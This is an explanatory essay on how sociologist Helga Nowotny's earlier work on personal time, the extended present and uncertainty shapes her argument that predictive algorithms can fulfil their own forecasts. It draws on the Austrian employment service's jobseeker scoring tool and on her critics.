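# How Helga Nowotny's earlier work on time and uncertainty shapes her view of AI

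## What does Helga Nowotny say about predictive algorithms?

Helga Nowotny (born 1937) is an Austrian sociologist of science. She took a doctorate in law at the University of Vienna, taught penal law and criminology there, and moved to New York with her husband in 1965. In the interview *Helga Nowotny in Conversation with Elena Esposito* (2022), she recalls that there was little demand in New York for an Austrian criminal lawyer, so she decided "from one day to the next" to study sociology at Columbia University, where Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton taught her. She later became Professor of Science and Technology Studies (STS) at ETH Zurich. STS examines how research works in practice and how societies shape the technologies they use. She was a founding member of the European Research Council, which funds research across Europe, and its President from 2010 to 2013.

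The works that matter here run from 1989 to 2025:

- 1989: *Eigenzeit*, on the time a person experiences and claims as their own (English title: *Time: The Modern and Postmodern Experience*)
- 1994: *The New Production of Knowledge*, a joint book on "Mode 2" research, which takes place in the context of its application; *Re-Thinking Science*, with Peter Scott and Michael Gibbons, followed in 2001
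- 2015: *The Cunning of Uncertainty*
- 2017: "Eigenzeit. Revisited", on digital media and the experience of time
- 2021: *In AI We Trust*
- 2023: *Die KI sei mit euch*, the German edition of that book, with a new preface on GPT-4
- 2025: an essay on friction, meaning the deliberation and delay that automated efficiency removes

Nowotny writes in her essay *In AI We Trust* (*The Montréal Review*, 2021) that an algorithm "is nothing mysterious" and, in its simplest form, is a set of rules for a calculation. A predictive algorithm finds patterns in past data and uses them to estimate what a person or system will do next. A bank, for instance, might use one to find which features of borrowers went with repayment in thousands of old loans, and then to give each new applicant a probability of repaying. That probability describes how people who resembled the applicant behaved, though people can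 easily read it as a fact about the applicant.

### The argument of *In AI We Trust*

The thesis of Nowotny's *In AI We Trust* (2021) is what she calls the paradox of prediction. People use AI to gain control over the future, but they lose some of their agency over it because AI can make them act as it predicts.

Nowotny told Esposito that algorithms use data from the past, "as the future has no data as yet". Their predictions are therefore extrapolations with a probability attached. She grants that extrapolation can work superbly in well-defined domains with fixed rules, such as chess, Go and protein folding. Social behaviour is different because predictions can change it. A patient who hears a risk score may start to live differently, whereas predicting how a protein folds has no effect on the protein.

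In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, her overview of the book, Nowotny gives several reasons why people take a probability as guidance. The mathematics makes the output seem objective. Most of the systems are black boxes even to experts, which encourages people to believe that the systems know more than they do. Older statistics described averages and groups, but a predictive algorithm gives one person a result about that person, much as an oracle did (a comparison she takes from Esposito), and the person loses sight of the probability. She also writes in the book that people crave certainty so strongly that they feel relief even at a bad forecast, because at least they know what will happen.

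People change their behaviour in response to what algorithms predict. Institutions also act on predictions when they use scores to sort people, and Nowotny gives examples such as courts, insurers, health care, schools and state unemployment offices. These responses help to produce the predicted outcome. Each prediction that comes true makes the algorithm seem more reliable, and people defer to it more. Nowotny sees this leading to a return to determinism, the belief that the future is already fixed, which she thinks modern societies escaped only a few centuries ago.

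### How a forecast can make itself true

The most important step in Nowotny's argument is that people's adjustments to a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. She calls this power of predictions performativity, and the idea is much older than AI. In 1928 the American sociologist W. I. Thomas held that when people define a situation as real, it has real consequences. Merton turned this into a mechanism in 1948 and named it the self-fulfilling prophecy. By his definition, which King and Mertens quote in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, it starts with a false definition of a situation, which evokes new behaviour that makes the false definition true. In his example, customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and it fails. Nowotny openly links her idea to the concept from Merton, who had taught her. She adds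 that these prophecies "now can be scaled up", as she told Esposito, and can hold large parts of society in their grip.

An invented example shows how a wrong prediction can come true because people act on it. Two groups, blue and green, each contain 100 jobseekers. Everyone in both groups has a 40% chance of finding work within a year if the employment service gives them its usual training. A model correctly scores the green group at 40% but wrongly scores the blue group at 25%. The service is short of money, so it withdraws training from the blue group, where it seems wasted. A year later, 40 green jobseekers and 25 blue jobseekers have work.

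An auditor who now compares the scores with the results will find no error in either group. But the blue group's score was 15 points too low when the model produced it, and 15 people who would have had jobs are out of work. If the service retrains the model on the new records, the blue group will score 25% again. King and Mertens observe that self-fulfilling prophecies give no error signal, because the predictions come true and this hides the mistake. Only a comparison between people who were offered training and people who weren't would reveal it. If the service had kept offering training to a randomly chosen half of the blue group, about 20 of those 50 people would have found work, compared with 12 or 13 of the other 50.

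The service acts on the score whether or not people in the blue group believe it or know it exists, and they bear the result. This matters for Nowotny's argument because she mostly describes people who believe a forecast and conform to it. Scepticism would help them, but it doesn't help a jobseeker who has lost training because the service acted on a score.

Forecasts can also defeat themselves. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025) count self-negating predictions as performative because they, too, change what they predict. If people leave a valley because of a flood warning, the predicted deaths do not occur, and those who left have more control over their future than before. A prediction can therefore be performative without reducing agency, and Nowotny's paradox concerns the forecasts that people fulfil.

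Some forecasts have no effect at all. Nowotny points out that epidemiologists had long warned of a pandemic, yet governments were still unprepared in 2020. She concludes that people act on a forecast only if they believe it strongly enough, and she asks which forecasts we believe and which we discard. The paradox is therefore best read as applying only where somebody trusts a forecast enough to act on it and the action pushes events towards the forecast. Both conditions need to be checked in each case.

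### The Austrian employment service's algorithm

A real system comes close to the invented one, and Nowotny uses it in her book. The Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), Austria's public employment service, developed a scoring tool officially called AMAS and widely known as the AMS algorithm. Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed its design from technical and policy documents. It consisted of logistic regressions, which are formulas that turn a list of characteristics into a probability. The inputs included age, gender, education, health impairments, care duties, employment history and the state of the regional labour market. Two thresholds then sorted people:

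| Group | Predicted chance | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | at least 66% for three months' work within the next seven months | little, since they would find work anyway |
| Middle | everyone else | the bulk of counselling and costly programmes |
| Low | below 25% for six months' work within the next two years | cheaper support from outside providers |

In the example model the developers published, being a woman lowered the score, and care duties counted against women only. The AMS replied that this was the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Allhutter and colleagues answer that a service that acts on such a score can reinforce that reality. People the system classes as hopeless may lose resources and do worse, and their results then go back into the model.

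The scores could be self-fulfilling only if the programmes had been helping the low group, because withdrawing useless programmes would change nothing. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether they helped in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*. They worked out how the algorithm would have sorted people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before any scoring could have influenced who got what, and compared the effects of four kinds of programme. Wage subsidies and publicly created jobs helped the low group more than the middle group. Training was not consistently less effective for the low group either, though the planned shift might have brought some gain for courses from external providers. The low group therefore stood to lose from the shift, and the AMS's stated reason for it was largely mistaken.

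The effect would probably have been milder than in the blue group example. Advisers could overrule the score. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a report on the later court ruling, the low group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures and lost only expensive specialist training.

The AMS began trials in November 2018 and planned to make the tool compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited its use from that date because it lacked a proper legal basis, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, recounts. That court sent the dispute back to a lower one, which ruled for the AMS in September 2025. The ruling had little practical effect. *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, published by VOL.AT, reports that the AMS had deleted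 everything connected with the system in autumn 2020 and that its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. The case gives Nowotny a well-documented design in which a forecast could have fulfilled itself, but nobody observed this happening.

### Astrid Mager's review

Astrid Mager, who co-wrote the 2020 analysis of the AMS algorithm, works at the Institute of Technology Assessment of the Austrian Academy of Sciences. In *Das Dilemma mit der Zukunft*, Mager (2023) reviewed the German edition favorably. She is convinced by Nowotny's main point, that algorithmic prediction is the present form of techno-utopianism, the belief that technology will solve social problems.

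Mager's account of the paradox differs a little from Nowotny's. Mager stresses that algorithms project past data into the future and so carry old biases forward. That is a serious problem, but it is separate from performativity. A score that reflects discrimination against women may already be accurate when the model produces it, whereas the blue group's score was false at first and became accurate later. Mager also writes that the AMS's sorting of jobseekers led to discrimination, but the tool never got past its trials, so its history does not support so strong a claim.

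Mager does not object to the mechanism itself, but she questions the remedy in her last sentence. Nowotny calls for wisdom in dealing with algorithms, and Mager remarks that the reader is left to imagine whether such wisdom would include radical measures on the climate crisis, global inequality and capitalist exploitation. Herzfeld, in a review of *In AI We Trust*, similarly writes that Nowotny rightly faults attempts to reduce ethics to a checklist but does not present much of an alternative.

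Nowotny's text partly answers this criticism, because she links technology to economic power. In the introduction to *In AI We Trust* she writes that it is "never technology alone" that brings about social change, that new technologies create markets which further boost global capitalism, and that accelerated technological change deepens existing inequalities. In the 2023 preface she goes further, attacking the concentration of economic power in a small corporate elite and suggesting that controlling AI may take entirely new institutions and a new kind of legislation. She therefore does not overlook capitalism, but this hardly meets Mager's request for measures, because she does not say what the new institutions would do to the AMS or to a technology company.

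### From forecasts to GPT-4

The preface to the German edition, *Die KI sei mit euch*, is largely about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Nowotny opens with what amounts to a new version of the paradox, that the room for human action is narrowing and widening at the same time, at frightening speed. She explains that a language model simulates conversation by estimating how likely one word is to follow another. In that technical sense, GPT-4 is also a predictive algorithm. The failings she lists (it invents facts and cannot name its sources) are those of systems in spring 2023, and her argument does not depend on them.

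It depends more on how people attribute agency. They readily treat things as if they had intentions, a habit the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Nowotny argues that developers exploit this habit when they build systems that write "I" and adopt a warm, personal tone. She also worries, though the book's account of forecasts does not require it, that if each person comes to live in a "personalised" reality shaped by AI, people may no longer be able to share their realities with one another.

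The argument about forecasts seems to apply only in part to language models. In the jobseeker case, the algorithm predicts something about a person, and somebody's reaction makes the prediction come true. A language model predicts words, so when it drafts a letter, it makes no forecast about the reader's life that the reader could fulfil.

However, the mechanism applies in full when a chatbot's answer contains a forecast. Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether she should apply to medical school, and it answers that her chances are poor. If she does not apply, she will not get in, and the answer will look correct, just as the blue group's score did. If she had asked the chatbot to tidy up her application instead, the paradox would not apply, and Nowotny's remaining concern would be how much authority the student gives to a program that writes like a person.

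## How did Eigenzeit lead to her idea of a "digital time machine"?

Nowotny had been writing about time for more than forty years when *In AI We Trust* appeared. She told Esposito that her interest began on a sabbatical in Cambridge, when she had no obligations and wondered what it meant to have so much time. The anthropologist Edmund Leach opened his private library to her, and she read whatever she could find on the subject. She then gave a lecture at a conference in Japan on how the measurement of time and social structures shape each other, and published it in 1975.

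The sociologist Norbert Elias later became a close friend of Nowotny's in Bielefeld, where they were neighbours. She calls him the closest she had to a role model and mentions their shared interest in time, but she does not credit him with the idea of Eigenzeit. Their ideas do seem similar, though. In a 1984 essay on time, Elias argued that time is a relation people make when they use one sequence of events, such as the movement of a clock's hands, to measure another. The Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW), a Berlin arts centre, summed up Nowotny's 1989 book in similar terms when it announced her 2015 lecture *Eigenzeit Revisited*, saying that people make time and are not at the mercy of a universal one.

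### One's own time and everyone else's

Eigenzeit is the German physics term for proper time, the time shown by a clock that travels with a body. In Einstein's theory, clocks that move differently can measure different amounts of time, and each is correct. If a spacecraft flies at 80% of the speed of light for ten years by clocks on Earth, the clock on board advances only six years, which is ten years multiplied by √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. In *Time*, the English edition of *Eigenzeit*, Nowotny notes that for Einstein every body has its own time, and that he thought we could imagine as many clocks as we want.

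Nowotny uses Eigenzeit sociologically to mean the time a person experiences and claims as their own, within the time that society organises. The analogy with physics is limited. A physicist can use a formula to convert one body's proper time into another's without either body losing anything. But a nurse whose shift starts at six in the morning has to fit her sleep and her children around it, and no formula can determine how much of the day is hers.

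Nowotny uses history to explain why people feel this conflict so sharply. Around 1200, people in some European cities began wanting to know the time. States later needed punctual soldiers and pupils, and factories needed punctual workers. Schools drilled children in punctuality, often brutally, to prepare them for work, until people expected it of themselves. In 1884 an international conference divided the world into 24 time zones. The first telephones carried stock market prices, and satellites later let people everywhere watch the same event at once. Each person's local time now had to fit into a single world time.

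Nowotny writes that people responded with another new desire, which was to have more time for themselves. Their machines already saved them time, but they lacked "temporal sovereignty", some control over how their own time interlocks with everyone else's. This makes time a political matter, and Nowotny devotes a chapter to how societies distribute work and time. She had little time of her own when she wrote the book, because she was running a research institute. She remembers thinking "Either now or never" when she had five weeks to finish it as a scholar in residence in Bellagio, Italy.

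### The extended present

The 1989 book also contains a thesis about the future, which matters more for her later work on AI. HKW reprinted part of the argument in *100 Jahre Gegenwart*, a brochure for the programme that her 2015 lecture opened. Nowotny writes there that people in the machine age thought of time as a line running towards an open future. They expected inventions to lead to further inventions that nobody could predict, and they took this unpredictability as proof that progress would come.

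By the late twentieth century that confidence had gone. Industry had produced so many new things that the old ones were piling up, and people felt an urgent need to recognise an innovation's consequences early enough to steer them. So they began to deal with the future in advance, and the boundary between present and future dissolved into what Nowotny calls the extended present.

A nineteenth-century manufacturer could build and sell a machine without planning for what came later. A modern company planning a new washing machine also considers when the model will saturate the market, when a successor will make it obsolete and what will happen to the scrap, so it is already planning much of the next decade's business this year.

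Nowotny writes that the extended present "has chosen the future and not vice versa". When people believed in progress, the prospect of a better future motivated them and justified what they did. In the extended present, they choose among possible futures according to what they can foresee and manage now. The future loses much of its appeal as a separate time in which things will be different.

Forecasting was already part of this thesis in 1989. Nowotny described how modellers had come to regard straight-line extrapolation as inadequate for changes in the world's climate, population or economy. They used statistics and simulation to look for deviations from the trend, and for regularities in those deviations. If a forecast can include surprises, an institution can prepare for more of them, and the circle between prediction and control begins to close. Nowotny identified this closing circle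 as the central issue of the extended present. She also thought that relying on it was dangerous, because the forecasting instruments were inadequate and human action could always produce something unforeseen. She wrote that systems had to remain tolerant of error.

### What changed in "Eigenzeit. Revisited"

Nowotny returned to the book in a lecture at HKW on 30 September 2015. A German version of the lecture appeared in 2016 in *Die Zeit der Algorithmen* ("The Time of Algorithms"), and an English version in 2017.

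Her main addition concerns small digital devices. In *An Orderly Mess*, the 2017 book that contains the English version, Nowotny describes a "medial" Eigenzeit, the time that people have to themselves in order to spend it with those who are absent. A commuter who writes to her sister from the train is an example. In 1989, people wanted to win time back from others, whereas the commuter uses her own time to be with someone else. The sister may not answer until the evening, so the two are in touch but not at the same time. Nowotny finds that the devices have made people's lives less simultaneous, although the 1989 book began with technologies that let the whole world experience events together.

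She also became more critical of the extended present. Von Schubert, who worked on the HKW programme, summarises the argument of the German version in *100 Years of Now and the Temporality of Curatorial Research*. An expanding "now" uses up both the past and the future, because people forget history and consume the resources of later generations. Taking time out or living more slowly may be valuable, but it doesn't change how time is organised.

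In its announcement of the lecture, HKW named "life with big data" and the destruction of natural resources as two developments central to understanding the present. HKW did not explain there how big data connects personal time with prediction, but the connection is easy to reconstruct. The commuter's phone can record when she is awake, whom she writes to and what makes her stop scrolling. A company can use those records, including those from the hours she regards as most her own, to estimate what she will do next.

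Nowotny writes that the present extends into the future, but that the future remains "as radically open as it is inherently uncertain". People bring forecasts and plans into the present, and these can turn out to be wrong.

### The digital time machine

Nowotny used the new phrase soon afterwards in "Life in the Digital Time Machine", a lecture she gave in Singapore in November 2019, according to her *Invited Lectures*. She used the same title for the Wittrock Lecture in Uppsala in 2020 and for the first chapter of *In AI We Trust*.

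In the Wittrock Lecture she adds digital time to three older kinds. Physical time is what clocks measure, biological time governs sleep and ageing, and social time includes working weeks and school terms. Digital time is the time of computational operations. In *Between the mud and the sky*, a section of the book's first chapter, she traces it to the mid-1940s, when a small group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton designed and built an electronic digital computer and code began to run at electronic speed.

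In Nowotny's version of the time machine, forecasts bring the future to people in the present, whereas a traveller in a fictional time machine leaves the present to visit the future. For example, a navigation app might predict at eight o'clock that a road will be jammed by twenty past, and a driver turns off before the jam forms. Nowotny describes the present as both extended and compressed. She may mean that the present reaches further ahead, so more crowds into each moment. The driver has to deal with both the traffic in front of her and the traffic predicted for twenty minutes later.

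Nowotny herself links the idea to her earlier work. When Esposito raised the extended present in their 2022 interview, Nowotny replied that people now inhabit "a kind of digital time machine", because the future has come into the present. She said that the extended present and the future moving into the present are "exactly the same". She had "anticipated" this development, she said, "without knowing how it would turn out", and she described predictive algorithms as an integral part of extending the present.

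### A new case or a later reading?

The 1989 text supports much of this, because its account of the extended present already included simulation, prediction and control. The Austrian jobseeker algorithm fits the thesis well, since the employment service planned to use an estimate about the next two years to decide what support people got now.

Digital time, by contrast, is an idea Nowotny developed after *Eigenzeit*, although by her own dating digital time itself was already more than forty years old when the book came out. Discussing the 1987 stock market crash in the book, she writes that networked computers programmed with conditions for buying and selling had brought the standardisation of time to a new peak. She treated those computers as the latest stage of world time and did not yet give computation a time of its own.

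The larger change concerns who is in control. In *Eigenzeit* (1989), people chose among futures, and the danger was that their instruments were too weak. In the prediction paradox, people start to act as predicted, so a convincing instrument may be more dangerous than a poor one. This nearly reverses the earlier formula, since a forecast now influences what people do in the present. The subjects of the forecasts also change, from climate, economies and product life cycles to individual jobseekers or patients, who may respond to their scores.

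Algorithmic forecasting is therefore an example of the extended present, but the extended present does not imply the prediction paradox. A society can gain control by dealing with its future in advance, as it does when it builds a flood barrier. To get from the extended present to the paradox, Nowotny also needs the claim that people fulfil the forecasts they believe, which comes from Merton's sociology rather than her work on time.

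The thesis may also be too broad. In *Senses of Time*, Susen (2026) accepts that the future pervades the present but doubts that this is especially new. The sociologist Gerard Delanty holds that people now experience the world through the future more than ever before. Susen replies that people in earlier periods did so too, for example when they followed political ideologies that promised a different society. His caution applies to Nowotny as well. Life insurers in the eighteenth century were already using mortality tables to set premiums, so they too based present decisions on an estimated future. If the extended present covers those tables, it cannot explain what predictive algorithms have changed.

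It is harder to establish whether digital technology has changed how people experience time. Nowotny admits that the evidence on digital clocks is inconclusive, so this part of her account rests mainly on interpretation. Her argument about forecasts does not depend on it, because a jobseeker can lose a training place over a score regardless of how he experiences time.

### Is acceleration the real cause?

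The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa offers a rival explanation. In his theory of social acceleration, published in 2005, faster production, transport and communication speed up social change. What people have learned goes out of date sooner, and they feel that their whole lives are speeding up. Eventually they can no longer plan over a lifetime, so they live from one short project to the next. Past, present and future stop being distinct, and society reaches a state Rosa calls "rasender Stillstand", or stagnation at top speed.

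Rosa and Nowotny describe a similar loss of the future as a separate horizon, but Rosa attributes it to speed. Nowotny holds that acceleration is no longer the dominant experience of time and attributes the loss to people bringing the future into the present to manage it.

Fuchs (2019), in *Theoretical Perspectives*, the opening chapter of *Precarious Times*, finds Rosa's theory too one-dimensional because it treats every other way of living in time as a by-product of acceleration. She nevertheless thinks it captures a pressure that many people feel, and cites a 2015 survey of German workers in which 42% felt that their performance targets kept rising and 51% reported that they could not influence their workload. The first figure fits Rosa's theory. The second fits Nowotny's 1989 view at least as well, since it measures a lack of control over one's time, which a person can suffer at any speed.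 The philosopher Byung-Chul Han, whom Fuchs also discusses, goes further than Nowotny and treats acceleration as only a symptom. In his view, time has broken up into disconnected points, and people no longer have a story that connects those points.

Nowotny has not dropped the word "acceleration". The announcement of a later lecture, IIASA's *The future requires wisdom*, refers to "the acceleration of digitalization that we are experiencing today". This fits her view if technology is changing faster but people mainly notice something else, such as how often forecasts direct what they do. But a survey of workloads cannot show whether people notice this more than acceleration. She would need evidence that compares the two experiences.

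For predictive algorithms in particular, her explanation works better than Rosa's. Speed matters, because a computer can score a whole population and update the results every day, but a forecast can fulfil itself without that speed. A clerk could have worked out a jobseeker's score from the Austrian formula by hand in an afternoon, and if the employment service had then withdrawn useful training, the jobseeker's chances would have fallen just as far.

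## Why does she want uncertainty embraced, and what follows for AI?

Nowotny's work on time describes how forecasts came to fill the present. Her work on uncertainty explains why people want so many forecasts and what they may lose by trusting them. In the introduction to *In AI We Trust*, she writes that the book brings together these two strands of her earlier work.

The main text of the second strand is *The Cunning of Uncertainty* (2015). She developed many of its ideas at the European Research Council, and while still its president she gave a lecture with the same title at the London School of Economics. The lecture announcement, ACF London's *Sir Karl Popper Lecture* (2013), already includes an idea about computers that she returns to in her writing on AI. Greater computing power produces more data and therefore more complexity, yet it promises ever more certainty.

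### What is cunning about uncertainty?

Nowotny argues in the book that people cannot abolish uncertainty and should learn to use it. Nielsen (2017), in *The cunning of uncertainty*, points out that she uses "cunning" in an older sense of skilful, resourceful, even wise, rather than the current sense, which suggests deceit. The word is a metaphor, since uncertainty has no aims. It describes how surprises upset plans but also open up possibilities nobody had planned for.

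People have always craved certainty. In one of the book's examples, from about 3,000 years ago, diviners in Shang dynasty China carved questions into turtle shells or ox shoulder blades, applied heat, and read the answers in the cracks. The questions concerned harvests, military campaigns and the fate of the rulers, according to Dunlop's retelling in *Science and the future*. Nowotny compares these bones to today's algorithms and simulation models, which she thinks are far better tools serving the same craving.

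Promises are another way to make the future more certain. If a supplier promises bricks for Friday, a builder can hire bricklayers for Monday. Stepney (2022), in a book review, describes promises as bringing part of the future into the present, and adds that rules do something similar by reducing people's options. But promises can fail, and Nowotny criticises grant applicants who promise too much, because overpromising damages trust when the results disappoint.

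Risk management is a third way, and Nowotny thinks it has changed what people mean by risk. Edgren (2019) sets out the argument in *Nowotny, Helga. 2016. The Cunning of Uncertainty*. Taking a risk once meant daring to stake something valuable, with the possibility of winning or losing, whereas danger meant only harm. Many people now treat risk as a quantity to calculate and contain, and they confuse it with both danger and uncertainty. Not knowing what will happen therefore frightens them, and fear makes them consider too few possibilities. For example, someone who puts her savings into a new company takes a risk in the older sense, but an adviser who looks only at what she might lose will tell her not to do it.

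Nowotny accepts that science and large amounts of data have extended what people can predict. She objects to overconfidence in prediction, because in a complex system a small change can have a very large effect and people's actions have unintended consequences. She writes that even the best algorithms cannot guard against surprises, and gives the financial crash of 2008 as her example.

### Research and provisional certainty

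Nowotny's strongest case for uncertainty comes from basic research, where not knowing the answer is the reason for doing the work. At the European Research Council she met what she calls "an administrative culture of control with a very low tolerance of uncertainty". According to *The Cunning of Uncertainty, by Helga Nowotny* (Samuel, 2015), she thought that the demand to pinpoint a project's impact in advance merely moved the uncertainty elsewhere. This could happen because applicants who have to name their results beforehand will choose projects whose results they can already guess. The funder then knows better what it will get, but it is less likely to get anything new.

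Researchers want certainty too, and they test a result until their peers accept it. But Nowotny calls scientific certainty provisional, because researchers state the conditions under which a result holds and later work may replace it.

Research is not completely unpredictable, however. Nowotny told Esposito about meetings in Berlin where natural scientists said they would know something "in five years". When she asked how they could tell, they answered that they had new instruments and knew what these could deliver. It is therefore more reasonable for a funder to ask about instruments and methods than about what the instruments will find.

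The reviewers mostly praised the book. Samuel, an architect who was setting up a new school of architecture, was struck by Nowotny's question of how well teachers prepare young people for uncertainty while training them for certainty. But Samuel wished that Nowotny had drawn on feminism when discussing how people classify things to determine their value. This gap matters more now than in 2015, because many predictive algorithms classify, and in the example model for Austrian jobseekers, care duties lowered only women's scores. Dunlop reviewed the book alongside one by eight scientists and found that Nowotny asks readers to think, while the eight offer practical measures. Critics of *In AI We Trust* later made much the same complaint.

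### The open horizon

Nowotny applies the argument to AI at the end of her 2020 Wittrock Lecture. The argument depends on the idea of the open horizon, which she takes from the historian Reinhart Koselleck and had already used in *The Cunning of Uncertainty*. In earlier times, people who consulted oracles thought the future was settled but hidden. Between about 1750 and 1850, by Koselleck's dating, Europeans came to see it as undecided and partly theirs to shape. Nowotny told Esposito that this was one of humanity's greatest social inventions. It did not guarantee progress, and she credits Norbert Elias, an exile from Nazi Germany, with the insight that societies can fall back into barbarism at any time.

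She fears that predictive algorithms could close this horizon again. In a passage of *In AI We Trust* that Herzfeld quotes, she warns of "a closed and deterministic world run by efficient prediction machines".

This is too strong if taken literally. Fate, in the old sense, came true whatever people did. A 70% chance of repaying a loan leaves the outcome open, and the borrower's score may rise if she pays off another debt. Nowotny's fear makes more sense as a fear that the way people respond to predictions will close off other outcomes. If the borrower takes the score as a verdict, she may stop trying, and if every bank acts on it, her efforts may not help her.

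Nowotny also warns that people who can see further ahead easily fall for an illusion of control. But she doesn't want them to stop looking ahead, and she sees a great deal of forecasting as compatible with embracing uncertainty. In the introduction to *In AI We Trust*, she admires Singapore, where she found more debates, reports and policies about the future than anywhere else. Officials there planned carefully for many contingencies while accepting that the future was uncertain.

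### Prediction without understanding

Another worry in the lecture is that forecasts can work without anyone understanding why. This is harmless for some purposes, but people who want to change an outcome need to know what causes it. A walker who sees a barometer fall can take an umbrella without knowing any meteorology, but she can't prevent the rain by pushing the needle back up.

The Austrian employment service, for example, used an algorithm that estimated which people were unlikely to find work, but not which programmes would help them. The service assumed that costly programmes would do little for this group, but Eppel and colleagues later showed that this was largely mistaken.

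Nowotny seems to have been less worried about this in 2015. According to Edgren, she welcomed big data's potential to move science towards asking "what" rather than "why". Edgren objected that scientists who lose sight of the "why" may also lose sight of history, and preferred to keep both questions. If Edgren is right about the book, Nowotny moved towards her reviewer's position in the lecture, and this part of her view of AI corrects her earlier one.

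### Esposito's comparison with divination

Nowotny's comparison of algorithms with oracles comes from the sociologist Elena Esposito, who bases it on a contrast with traditional statistics. An insurer that expects about 50 of its 1,000 drivers to have an accident this year can set its premiums without knowing which 50. An algorithm gives each driver her own score, much as a diviner told a person about her own future. Esposito told Nowotny that probability measures what people don't know, yet the driver seems to learn something about herself from the algorithm.

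Nowotny agreed and went further, saying that we can never learn anything about one individual from probabilities. That is slightly too strong, because a probability can be useful to someone even though it doesn't settle what will happen to her. If 30 out of 100 similar drivers had an accident last year, a driver can't know from that figure whether she will have one, but it gives her a good reason to drive carefully.

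Divination is a good comparison for how people receive a forecast, but a weaker one for how forecasters can test it. A bank can compare thousands of credit scores with what borrowers later did and drop a model that predicts badly. But a self-fulfilling score passes this test because people acted on it.

### What about the weather?

Weather forecasts are a good test of Nowotny's argument because she admires them. Suppose a farmer hears that there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. She can mow her hay today, which she might not have thought of otherwise. The forecast gives the farmer less uncertainty and more choice, and it does not affect whether it rains. As long as the forecast was accurate, it would not matter to her if it came from a model that had learned only from old weather records and contained no physics.

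So uncertainty and an open future are different things. The farmer is better off knowing about the rain, because she cannot control it and the knowledge helps her with the things she can control. "Embrace uncertainty" is too broad as advice, because nobody gains from not knowing where a storm will land. Nowotny partly recognises the value of such knowledge, since she writes in the introduction to *In AI We Trust* that algorithmic predictions can help people cope with uncertainty and give them back some control.

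Her warning applies when a forecast changes how people treat its subject and this limits someone's options. That includes many forecasts about borrowers, patients, pupils and jobseekers. It can also include forecasts about nature, because people respond to them. If insurers read that a coastal town will flood more often and stop insuring its houses, families may leave and shops may close before any of the predicted floods.

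### Would honest probabilities be enough?

Nowotny favours stating probabilities properly so that people do not mistake them for certainties. She told Esposito that doctors often do not know how to explain a probability, so a patient may leave "shattered and depressed". In *The Cunning of Uncertainty* she wrote that numbers need words to go with them. A doctor may frighten a patient by saying that his risk has doubled. If the doctor adds that it has gone from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, the patient can see that he will probably be fine.

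Politicians may not want such answers. In her German memoir, *Zukunft braucht Weisheit*, Nowotny recalls that during the pandemic they pressed scientists for a clear yes or no, though an honest scientist could often say only "yes, under the following conditions".

Being told the probabilities honestly would help the patient, but it would not be enough for a jobseeker. Under the Austrian system's 25% threshold, somebody at 24% and somebody at 26% could have received different support even if the staff understood that their prospects were almost the same.

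In the invented example, the model could have reported two chances for the blue group's jobseekers, 40% with training and 25% without it. The service would then have seen that its decision about training changed their chances by 15 percentage points. Reporting both figures comes closer to what Nowotny wants from the open horizon than even an honest single probability, because it shows people what still depends on them. It is also harder, because someone has to find out what effect the training has.

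### Can AI break with the past?

Nowotny also claimed in 2020 that AI extrapolates from past work and so misses creative ruptures. There has since been a clear counterexample in mathematics. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refuted two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened.

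One of these assumptions concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers. Researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2, and had used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new method has an exponent of 1.9992. The practical gain is negligible, since for a million numbers it would save only about 1% of the steps, even if each step took no longer than before. But it shows that the assumption was false, and an AI system trained on past work found the proof.

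Nowotny's statement is therefore wrong as a general claim about what AI can do, but her argument about social forecasts still holds, because it never depended on AI being uncreative. A list of numbers doesn't change when somebody makes a prediction about it, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line. A prediction can, however, change a jobseeker's prospects, and the model that scores her still relies on what happened to other people in the past. An algorithm that ranked funding proposals by how much they resembled earlier successes would also still favour familiar ideas, even if the same technology could prove new theorems.

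The result even supports her older claim, in *The Cunning of Uncertainty*, that creativity "refuses to become subject to prediction". Producing something new is different from predicting it. Researchers had built on an assumption that turned out to be false, which is the kind of surprise she had called cunning.

### Wisdom as an answer

Nowotny's answer to all this is wisdom. The organisers of a conference on AI had used an algorithm to sort the participants into groups and had an AI write a haiku for each group. Nowotny disliked hers, so she wrote her own on the flight home, ending it with "future needs wisdom". She used the line as the title of a chapter in *In AI We Trust* and of a 2024 memoir in English. The German memoir that builds on it has the same title in German, *Zukunft braucht Weisheit*. IIASA dates the German book to 2025, but the date in its imprint is 2026.

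In the Complexity Science Hub interview *Wisdom is what our future needs* (2026), she defines wisdom as being open to experience, approaching knowledge from different perspectives, and being prepared for unexpected change. She illustrates it with the glider licence she earned as a teenager. A glider pilot has to release the steel cable at exactly the right moment. The risk never goes away, but the pilot can learn to prepare for it and then enjoy the flight. In the memoir she writes that accepting chance let her live with uncertainty, seeing it as the openness of the future instead of a threat. She urges young people to become "competent rebels", who insist that things could be different and learn enough to change them.

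Nowotny wants AI research to embrace ambiguity and draw on the humanities and cultural heritage. Herzfeld, who teaches at a school of theology in Minnesota, finds this proposal reasonable but vague. Herzfeld asks how a program could embrace ambiguity and still be useful, and whose heritage it should draw on, given that critics already find AI heavily biased towards Western culture.

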